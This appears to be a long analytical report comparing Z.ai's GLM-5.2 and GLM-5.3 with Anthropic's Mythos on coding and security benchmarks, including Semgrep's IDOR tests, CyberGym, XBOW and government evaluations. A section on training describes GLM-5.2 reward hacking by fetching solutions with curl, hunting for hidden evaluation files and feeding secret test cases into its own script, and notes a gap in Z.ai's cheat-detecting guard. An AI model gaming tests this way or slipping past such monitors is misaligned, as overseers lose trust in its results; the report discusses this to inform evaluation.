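Those scores were higher than GLM-5.2's. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%, while GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0%, although Anthropic used a different harness.

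Some of the praise also depended on Fable being unavailable. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic. CTech's *A 'mini DeepSeek moment' for Chinese AI* notes that he said this before Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable and Mythos.

### The forecast for early 2027

Elon Musk posted on X that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would arrive "Probably Q1", and Jie Tang of Z.ai replied, "won't take that long." In its headline on a story by Udinmwen (2026), *China's answer to Claude's Fable 5 comes top*, TechRadar expanded this into the "CEO" telling Musk that GLM would reach Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027.

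Tang founded Z.ai but doesn't run it. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists him as its chief scientist, and LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model* names Zhang Peng as chief executive. Tang's four words also don't specify which company he meant. CTech read them as a forecast about Z.ai, while ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* read them as one about China, and about Mythos instead of Fable.

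On any of these readings, Tang was talking about a future Chinese equal to Fable 5. He didn't claim that GLM-5.2 was already one, even though he had a commercial interest in doing so and Fable's customers were looking for a replacement that month. His reply is good evidence that Z.ai did not consider the two models equal overall in June 2026.

### Shortcuts during training

Z.ai was unusually open about a problem it had while training GLM-5.2. In reinforcement learning for coding, the model usually earns its reward if its program passes a set of tests. A model can also get the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The Decoder describes three ways in which GLM-5.2 did this:

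- It downloaded the solution from the code-sharing site GitHub with curl, a standard command for fetching files.
- It searched the computer for hidden evaluation files.
- It combined several commands to find the secret test cases and feed them into its own solution script.

GLM-5.2 did this more often than GLM-5.1. If such attempts earn rewards, training makes them more likely, and the model gets better at finding answers instead of writing code.

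Z.ai's guard uses a set of rules to flag suspicious commands, then a separate language model to judge whether each flagged command was meant to cheat. If it was, the guard blocks the command and returns dummy data, and the attempt continues. Z.ai chose this over ending the attempt because abandoned attempts make training unstable. A weakness of the design is that the second model never checks commands the rules miss. Neither The Decoder nor *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports how often GLM-5.2 cheated or how much the guard caught.

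The inflated scores were training rewards, which Z.ai doesn't publish, so the disclosure doesn't show that any figure on the model card is false. But a model that has learned to look for answers during training may also do so during a benchmark. Z.ai cut off internet access for DeepSWE and ProgramBench, and on NL2Repo it used rules and a judge model to catch unauthorised downloads. The model card lists no such precautions for SWE-bench Pro or Terminal-Bench, the two coding benchmarks whose results Z.ai emphasised most. SWE-bench Pro draws on real software projects, so some of the correct repairs may be online.

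GLM-5.2's lower score on CAISI's private benchmark could mean that shortcuts or contamination raised its public scores, or that it is weaker at that kind of task. Other companies' models also hack rewards, and Z.ai shouldn't be judged more harshly than developers who have disclosed less.

### The distillation allegation

Researchers at Graphistry, one of the two security firms whose tests started the comparisons with Mythos, said Z.ai might have illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by training GLM-5.2 on those models' answers without permission. Axios reported the suggestion but gave no evidence for it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

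Users have noticed that GLM-5.2 sometimes identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style. That fits the allegation but is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of Claude's writing and any new model may have learned from it. Z.ai also had limited time to use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, about six weeks at most before GLM-5.2 reached its first users. Earlier Claude models would have been easier to use, and *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) mentions a similar allegation that GLM-5.1 came from Opus 4.6.

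In February, Anthropic accused three other Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports the charge and does not list Z.ai among the accused.

If the allegation is true, it could affect how much the benchmark scores mean. Lebovic quotes an April White House memorandum saying that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" and lack the original's full ability. He replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's security skills as a counterexample. It isn't possible to tell from the weights alone whether Z.ai distilled another model, and the company hasn't published its training data.

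Z.ai had far less opportunity to copy Fable 5, which was on sale for only three days before the shutdown, or Mythos, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations.

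## The code-security test in which GLM-5.2 outscored Mythos

Z.ai published no comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos, so the claim that the two were equally good at security rests on outside tests. The best known are by Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws in code. Semgrep published one test on 22 June and another on 25 August, and only the second included Mythos. Both measured how well a model finds one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

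### What an IDOR is

An IDOR is a missing permission check that lets one user open another user's data. Suppose a customer logs in to a website and sees her own details at an address ending in `/user/1041`. If she changes the number to 1042 and the site shows her customer 1042's details without checking whether she is allowed to see them, it has an IDOR.

Real cases are often less obvious. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) describes a page with an address like `/organization/7/invoice/350`. The program may check that invoice 350 belongs to organisation 7 but still be unsafe if it doesn't also check that the user belongs to organisation 7. A reviewer who notices the invoice check could easily assume the page is protected.

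An IDOR is a missing permission check, so a scanner has no dangerous command to search for, as it does with many other flaws. Code without the check is harmless if the data is public or if another file does the check. In Semgrep's 2025 test, Claude Code running the older Sonnet 4 model reported 59 IDORs, but only 13 were real. It was wrong in all 37 of its reports on code that spread permission checks across the program or left them to the web framework.

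### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool found.

precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the code

Sonnet 4's precision in the 2025 test was 13/59, or 22%. Nobody could calculate its recall, because nobody knew how many IDORs the programs contained. Measuring recall requires code in which people have already found and labelled the flaws.

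Either measure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A tool that flags every page has perfect recall and is useless, and so is a tool that reports one obvious flaw and stops. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. A tool with 100% precision and 2% recall has an ordinary average of 51% but an F1 of 3.9%.

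### The June test had no Mythos in it

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported F1 scores of 39% for GLM-5.2, 28% to 37% for Claude Code, and 53% to 61% for Semgrep's own product, Semgrep Multimodal. Despite the title, Semgrep did not test Mythos.

The Claude model that GLM-5.2 beat was Opus 4.8. Ten days earlier, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) had called it Anthropic's most capable generally available model for security work, since Fable 5 hands such requests to Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a simulated-attack test, Opus 4.8 scored less than half as much as Mythos 5. Beating Opus 4.8 at finding IDORs was a good result for an open-weight model, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is as capable as Mythos.

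Semgrep warned that the result came from one task, one dataset and one run. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), published in July, explains how a typical run works:

1. Semgrep copies an open-source program whose IDORs its researchers have labelled.
2. The model gets a "guided prompt" that explains what an IDOR is, what to look for, what to ignore and how to investigate.
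3. A minimal harness lets the model open and search the program's files.
4. The model reports the flaws it found, and fixed rules match each report against the labels.

Semgrep improved the prompt before the June tests, which roughly doubled the recall of Opus and GPT. Recall was still low. Semgrep's explanation is that the models judge code well once they examine it, but in a large program they can overlook up to 90% of the endpoints, the places where the program accepts requests.

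### The August test

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 275 human-reviewed labels in four programs. Of these, 144 marked real IDORs and the rest marked safe code. Semgrep calls the Anthropic model only "Mythos", without giving a version. By late August this was probably Mythos 5.

The table shows some of the results. Costs are for one run of the test.

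| Model | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 38.2 | 51.0 | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3 | 29.4 | 43.5 | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0 | 24.7 | 37.2 | $9.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 | 23.5 | 36.4 | $18.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6 | 16.0 | 26.8 | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 80.0 | 13.9 | 23.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0 | 14.3 | 23.6 | $17.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 | $5.70 |
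| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9 | 6.7 | 12.5 | $0.17 |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, which gives the recall of 13.9%. The two F1 scores follow from the formula:

Mythos: 2 × 0.800 × 0.139 / (0.800 + 0.139) = 0.237

GLM-5.2: 2 × 0.826 × 0.160 / (0.826 + 0.160) = 0.268

Both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra therefore beat Mythos on all three measures, GPT-5.6 Terra by a much wider margin. Semgrep ranked Mythos fifth of 17 configurations on precision and fifteenth on recall. The order of the Claude models is strange if the test measures general security skill. Opus 4.7 matched Mythos's precision, found 69% more flaws, and did much better than its successor, Opus 4.8.

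### Semgrep tested Mythos differently

Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's product for finding flaws in code. It ran all the other models in the table with its own guided prompt. Semgrep therefore measured Mythos and Claude Security together, and acknowledges that it cannot separate their effects.

Claude Security also searches for many kinds of flaw, while the guided prompt asks only for IDORs and explains how to find them. Mythos's task was close to a full security sweep, which Semgrep had said in July it avoids asking models to do because the results vary wildly between runs. Semgrep says Mythos found many critical and high-risk flaws in the benchmark code, but only IDORs counted towards the score.

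Mythos was also graded differently. A language model with some supporting software judged its reports, while fixed rules matched the other models' reports to the labels. A judge model can accept a correct report that points to a slightly different place in the code than the label did, so its grading may have been more lenient. Semgrep says the choice of matching rule changed its results enough that it was rerunning the test.

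The broad search probably lowered Mythos's recall, but the judge model may have raised it. Some evidence suggests that Claude Security itself doesn't lower recall much. In Semgrep's test of 12 June, Opus 4.8 had a recall of 12.2% inside Claude Security and 12.6% with the guided prompt, although Claude Security cost $72.55 for each real flaw found, compared with $0.77 for the guided prompt. Mythos might respond differently, and Semgrep has not published a score for it with the guided prompt.

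The results depend heavily on the harness. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses on the same labels, and the highest recall was 6.5 times the lowest. The highest was 72.2%, in Semgrep's own product, and the guided prompt gave 24.7%. The lowest must have been about 11%, which is below Mythos. It probably came from OpenAI's Codex Security, since Semgrep (2026) reported a recall of 11.3% for that product in a follow-up two days later.

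Sol's recall varied by about 61 percentage points across harnesses, and GLM-5.2's published lead over Mythos is 2.1 points. Because one model had a tailored prompt and the other ran inside a general security product, a lead that small can't show which is better at finding IDORs.

### Checking the recall lead

The two recall figures also appear to have different denominators. The published precision and recall for Kimi K3, another open-weight model, fit 29 real flaws out of 119 better than the roughly 35 out of 144 given in the post of 25 August, which treats the total as the same for every model. GLM-5.2's figures also fit a total of 119.

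One run of GLM-5.2 cost $4.29. On 14 August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) had listed the same precision and recall for GLM-5.2 and a cost of $0.23 per real flaw found. These prices imply that the run found 19 real flaws, the only whole number that fits after allowing for rounding ($4.29 / $0.23 ≈ 18.7).

If GLM-5.2 found 19 real flaws out of 144, its recall would be 13.2%. Finding 19 gives the published 16.0% only if the total is 119. A count of 19 also fits the precision, since 19 real flaws in 23 reports is 82.6%. If GLM-5.2 instead found 23 flaws out of 144, its recall would also be 16.0%, but each flaw would have cost $0.19, and no whole number of reports would give a precision of 82.6%.

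Other models' figures point the same way.

| Model | Real flaws found (inferred) | Share of 119 | Share of 144 | Published recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 23.5% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19 | 16.0% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% |

The three Grok 4.6 rows fit a total of 115 rather than 119, and the Opus 5 figures fit neither. But 119 seems to date from Semgrep's test of 12 June, in which Opus 4.8's recall of 12.6% equals 15 out of 119. Semgrep may have added labels before it tested Mythos, or its fixed rules may work for only some of them.

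This is inferred from published figures, and Semgrep has not confirmed it. If it is right, GLM-5.2 found 19 flaws and Mythos found 20. GLM-5.2's F1 against 144 flaws would then be 22.8%, slightly below Mythos's 23.7%. GLM-5.2 could score higher than that on the full set, because some of the reports that Semgrep marked as wrong or left out might match the additional labels.

Even with the published figures, the lead is too small to rule out chance. The standard error is about 3.4 points for GLM-5.2's recall and 2.9 for Mythos's, which makes the standard error of the difference about 4.4 points, twice the lead itself. The precision lead of 2.6 points is weaker still. Mythos found 20 real flaws at 80.0% precision, which implies 25 reports, and GLM-5.2 seems to have made 23. One more false alarm would have cut GLM-5.2's precision to 79.2% (19 of 24), below Mythos's.

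Semgrep doesn't appear to have corrected the comparison. Its follow-up of 27 August repeated the 13.9% recall for Mythos without mentioning a different total for the other models. Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026), which covers the six posts on Semgrep's blog that month, mentions no rerun.

### GLM-5.2's fall from 39% to 26.8%

GLM-5.2's F1 score on Semgrep's benchmark fell by about 12 points between June and August, although Z.ai had not changed the model's weights. The table gives Semgrep's published F1 scores for four models with a guided prompt.

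| Date of Semgrep's post | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | – | 21.4% | – | – |
| 22 June | 39% | – | – | – |
| 22 July | 34.5% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 31.4% |
| 14 August | 26.8% | 23.6% | 36.9% | 48.0% |

Part of the change may come from how Semgrep averages its scores. In July it reported a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 23.8% for GLM-5.2, which give an F1 of 37.3%, but it published an F1 of 34.5%. Calculating F1 for each program or run and then averaging the results could produce such a difference.

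GLM-5.2 also gives different answers from one run to the next. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes an audit in which five models each scanned the same program five times. The program, the hardest of Semgrep's four, had 27 real IDORs. GLM-5.2 found about 14% of them in a typical scan and 22% across all five scans combined, so some scans missed flaws that others found. On Semgrep's stability measure, where 1 means a model finds the same flaws every time, GLM-5.2 scored 0.63 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.95. Semgrep based its June headline on a single run, but this audit suggests that GLM-5.2 needs several.

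However, random variation probably isn't the whole explanation. Between July and August, GLM-5.2's recall fell from 23.8% to 16.0%, while Luna's rose from 19% to 34.5%. Opus 4.8, the stable model in the audit, gained 13 points of F1 between June and July and then lost 11. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that Semgrep changed the prompt, the labels or the scoring between posts. Scores from different months are therefore hard to compare, and the 39% should not be compared with Mythos's 23.7% from August.

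Both the scores and the ranking changed. In July, Semgrep considered GLM-5.2 a viable alternative to Opus but advised against treating Kimi K3 as one. A month later, Kimi K3 was about ten points ahead of GLM-5.2.

On 14 August, Semgrep noted that the newer GLM-5.3 had scored below GLM-5.2, and promised to run both models several more times and update the post. It has not added those results. GLM-5.3's precision fell from 81.6% to 71.3% in the post of 25 August, possibly because of a rerun, but the figures for GLM-5.2 were exactly the same.

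The audit did produce decent evidence that GLM-5.2 was working out where the flaws were instead of recognising code from its training data, at least for the flaws it found in this one program. When Semgrep repaired the flaws that the models had found and scanned the program again, GLM-5.2 stopped reporting them. When Semgrep replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, GLM-5.2 still found most of the same flaws. It also did not flag safe code that closely resembled vulnerable code.

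All five models missed the same 19 of the 27 flaws. They found the IDORs in code for downloading files, a textbook example, but missed flaws with the same structure in code that handled documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep's own product found two of the 19. Mythos was not in the audit, so there is no way to tell whether the 20 flaws it found in August were the same easy cases that other models caught.

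### Semgrep's commercial interest

Semgrep sells a harness and argues in its posts that the harness matters more than the model. A low score for Mythos and a high score for a cheap open-weight model both help that argument. The follow-up of 27 August openly promotes Semgrep Multimodal, reporting that the product found 63 real IDORs that Mythos had missed and inviting readers to try it on their own code.

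That comparison also favours Semgrep Multimodal because the 63 flaws come from three runs, and only 40 of them turned up every time. Semgrep doesn't report repeated runs for Mythos. Its product also produced many more false alarms, with a precision of 57.5% against about 80% for Mythos. A company with few people to check the reports might reasonably prefer Mythos's shorter list.

Semgrep has been fairly open about its interest. It left its own product out of the main August tables, pointed out that it had tested Mythos differently, and published the audit in which its product missed most of the hard flaws. It also sells neither model, so its interest doesn't obviously favour GLM-5.2 over Mythos. Still, it designed the benchmark while developing a product that does well on it, and security companies often win their own tests. For example, Hasan ranked his own company's scanner first in *We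 benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, with a recall of 95% compared with 19% for Semgrep.

### Other kinds of flaw

Semgrep chose IDORs because they require reasoning about who may see what and a narrow task gives steadier results. It acknowledges that the scores may not apply to other kinds of flaw. When it tested GLM-5.2 on server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests, the share of flaws found over repeated scans of the same program dropped from 22% to 5.6%.

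Mythos became known for finding other kinds of flaw, including old bugs in operating systems. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes an earlier Semgrep experiment with two bugs that Mythos had found in FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Semgrep pointed several other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at the files that contained the bugs and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None of the models identified either bug in any trial.

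Semgrep has also had much better results from Mythos than the August score suggests. According to Plushcap, its researchers had early access to the model and used it with tools that analyse code and test running programs. They found 100 vulnerabilities in major open-source projects and confirmed each one by running the software.

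## Other security tests of GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym

Semgrep's tests only required a model to read source code and report flaws, not to show that anyone could exploit them. Other tests of Z.ai's models require more, and on most of them GLM-5.2 finished behind Mythos or level with models older than Mythos. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one benchmark, CyberGym, in August.

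### Finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw

Finding a flaw means noticing, mostly by reading the code, that part of a program is probably unsafe. The suspicion can be wrong, because code elsewhere may prevent the problem. Confirming the flaw means showing that the program does misbehave, usually by running it. Exploiting it means using the misbehaviour to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the computer. Many real bugs never become exploits, because a crash may only stop the program.

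*GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, describes an experiment by the researchers behind CyberGym in which AI agents caused 759 crashes across 60 software projects. Only 35 of the crashes still affected the latest versions, and manual checks confirmed 9 distinct, previously unknown flaws.

Some benchmarks score the stages separately. *BountyBench* (2025) has tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, and draws on 40 rewards that organisations offered for reporting them. Each test in the table below covers a different part of the work. XBOW is a company that has AI agents attack its customers' websites to find weaknesses.

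| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's IDOR test | Source code | A report that matches a labelled flaw | Finding |
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | Confirming |
| XBOW's web benchmark | A running web application, sometimes with its source code | A validated way to exploit the flaw | Finding and exploiting |
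| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | A known flaw | A working attack or, on ExploitBench, steps towards one | Exploiting |

### Graphistry's investigation test

Graphistry's CyBT-CTF tests how well a model can do the defender's job of working out what happened in a security incident. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which each task has an answer that the organisers can check. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 tasks, more than any other open-weight model, and tied with some set-ups that used proprietary models. eWeek doesn't name those set-ups, but the news aggregator ThreatCluster says in *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8.

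Neither account mentions a Mythos model among those tested. The results came out in June, when few outsiders could use any Mythos model. Graphistry's test is therefore evidence that GLM-5.2 was close to the models most customers could buy. Axios reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model Graphistry would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience.

Claude Opus solved 35 of the 59 tasks (59%) when it ran in Louie.ai, Graphistry's own harness. GLM-5.2 solved 47%. With so few tasks, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points if the runs are independent, so chance could explain it.

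*Breaking BOTS* (Meyerovich, 2026), a talk by a member of Graphistry, gives more evidence that the harness matters for this kind of work. It described a contest that involves investigating security logs, in which Claude scored 56% with no special preparation. A later system scored 100% by carrying out a full investigation before it saw any of the questions.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

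### XBOW's tests on web applications

XBOW did test Mythos, using a benchmark of real open-source web applications frozen at versions in which the company had already found vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), a model gets 80 actions, each a command or short program, and passes only if the system finds a validated way to act on the vulnerability. XBOW runs the models inside its own agents, which makes its comparison more even than Semgrep's August test, where Mythos ran in a different product from the other models.

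In July, XBOW concluded in *The Rise of Affordable Models* that the newer, cheaper models were not the next Mythos. It said Mythos was still stronger, in some cases "by a meaningful margin", and that GLM-5.2 resembled a strong closed model from several months earlier. XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year sooner. The post calls the Anthropic model only "Mythos", but XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) lists Mythos Preview among the models it evaluated up to July.

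XBOW soon added Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports that Grok eventually solved about 93% of the vulnerabilities, slightly more than Mythos or GPT-5.5 within the range tested. Mythos and GPT-5.5 did better in shorter runs. XBOW gives GLM-5.2's results only in charts, with no solve rate in the text.

The ranking changes when XBOW compares the models by cost. GLM-5.2 starts producing results at a lower cost than Grok, so it may be the better choice for someone with only a few cents per target. At about $1, Grok solves roughly 75% and the nearest alternatives about 65%. At a few dollars, Grok approaches 90%, and at the highest budgets GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead.

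The July comparison focused on black-box testing, in which the model can use the website but can't see its source code. This probably understates Mythos Preview's advantage, because reading code is its greatest strength. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 on the web benchmark, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. Semgrep's August test only involved reading source code, so XBOW's finding is another reason to suspect that the set-up, as well as the model, limited Mythos's performance there.

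Ziegler found Mythos Preview good but less impressive at validating exploits. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. It was also expensive, and XBOW could get more accuracy for less money by running another model for longer.

XBOW sells the system that connects models to live websites, so it benefits if readers conclude that models need such a system. This commercial interest gives it no obvious reason to favour Mythos over GLM-5.2.

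### Attacks with many steps

GLM-5.2 was weakest at attacks in which each step depends on the one before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

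AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The closed models that AISI matched with the open-weight ones came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen.

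The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). GLM-5.2 solved three self-contained tasks that required several steps, but none of the challenges on CyScenarioBench, the benchmark of complete simulated attacks. It often finished a challenge's early stages but failed to carry its progress through the rest.

Anthropic reported scores of about 30% or higher on the same benchmark for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The test conditions may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Irregular rated GLM-5.2's overall security ability close to that of Opus 4.6, but found GLM-5.2 less reliable.

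### GLM-5.3's ten-task lead on CyberGym

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2%, so the improvement came entirely from further training.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built CyberGym from flaws that OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, had found in 188 software projects. A model's score depends heavily on how much it is told about each flaw beforehand. In the researchers' tests, the older GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. The public leaderboard entries for Z.ai's earlier models use the second of four levels of information, at which the model gets the source code and a short description of the flaw. Z.ai doesn't state the level in its notes on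 GLM-5.3.

Sources also disagree about which Claude model scored 83.8%. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the score to "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which refers to the switch to Opus 4.8 on blocked requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attribute it to Mythos 5, which seems more likely. The same column of the model card lists 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which matches Anthropic's published score for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. And if Opus 4.8 had handled most of the CyberGym tasks, the result should have been closer to its own score of 78.1%.

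GLM-5.3 solved about 1,273 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and Mythos 5 about 1,263, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points, so two equally good models would finish at least 0.7 points apart about 60% of the time. Comparing the models task by task could be more precise, but a ten-task lead would be statistically significant only if their results differed on about 25 tasks or fewer. Z.ai also reports only one run.

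The choice of harness affects scores more than the choice between these models. In July, Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reported that the older GLM-5.2 had solved 1,278 tasks, or 84.8%, in the company's multi-agent system. That is slightly more than GLM-5.3 solved a month later in Claude Code, the harness Z.ai used. The difference was larger for GLM-5.1, which scored 68.7% in Claude Code and 84.0% in Tencent's system.

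Tencent gave its agents only the source code and description, allowed one attempt per task and blocked web searches, so the agents probably didn't get their result by looking up the answers online. Z.ai also restricted internet access and removed the projects' version histories, which could have revealed the fixes. These precautions don't rule out that the models saw the flaws in training, since the flaws became public between 2017 and April 2025.

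### Behind on exploitation

GLM-5.3 clearly trailed on the benchmarks that require an attack. The table gives the scores from Z.ai's model card, assuming the Claude column refers to Mythos 5. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, and its two numbers show how many were solved within a two-hour and a six-hour limit.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 / 130 |
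| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 / 39 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 / 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 / 293 |

On ExploitGym with the shorter budget, Mythos 5 leads GLM-5.3 by 76 tasks, or 8.7 points. The lead is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The test conditions are a better reason for caution about the comparison. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a second article published after the weights came out, notes that Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed and did not list the Claude and GPT models among those it tested itself. Their scores therefore probably came from elsewhere.

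Kimi K3's results show that a model can be much better at one of the two abilities than the other. Z.ai lists it at 80.0% on CyberGym, ahead of Opus 4.8. But when the US and UK government institutes tested it on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

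A higher score on CyberGym doesn't guarantee better results at finding flaws either. GLM-5.3 solved about 110 more CyberGym tasks than GLM-5.2 but scored lower than it on Semgrep's IDOR test that same month.

### Why Z.ai delayed the weights

Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used them.

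The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities but described its security skills as "emergent" because they developed faster than expected. The gains were largest in exploitation.

Z.ai also opened a public register of vulnerabilities. Axios reported this as a claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, but the register attributes fewer to the models alone. According to noze, it listed 2,436 findings on 18 August, including 1,364 from a company called Clouditera Security and others from university laboratories. Only 53 had been disclosed, so outsiders could not yet check most of them.

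Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early. The licence is close to the MIT licence, but a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model.

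## The US government's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conducted the broadest test of GLM-5.2 against a Mythos model. CAISI itself ran GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks in security, software, science and mathematics, and Mythos Preview scored higher on eight. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July 2026 and published it on 17 July.

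CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to pay more attention to AI's commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar ones. The centre became CAISSI after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

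### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the results don't depend on Z.ai's service. It used the compressed FP8 version, which seems to be the one Z.ai serves to its customers, with Z.ai's recommended settings and reasoning set to the maximum. CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services.

For tasks that require actions, CAISI ran the models in a standard harness called ReAct, in which a model reasons, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and repeats. Using ReAct avoids the mismatch in Semgrep's August test.

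CAISI also gave the models the same budget. On PortBench and CTF-Archive, two of the benchmarks, it was a million weighted tokens per task:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads the conversation at every step. If a model writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million tokens of new text and processes 18.5 million tokens of total input, these count as 400,000, 230,000 and 370,000 tokens respectively, which add up to a million. The limit on SWE-Bench Verified was half as large, and the limit on ExploitBench was 300 messages.

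The equal-token rule doesn't account for differences in price. On tasks that both models solved every time, the UK's AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For the same money, a buyer could therefore run GLM-5.2 about two and a half times for each Opus 4.6 attempt, which might narrow the gap on some tasks.

For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, the filters that developers place around a model. The developers had agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. All the models kept the refusal behavior they had learned in training. Without the safeguards, the American models may have scored higher than the versions available to customers would.

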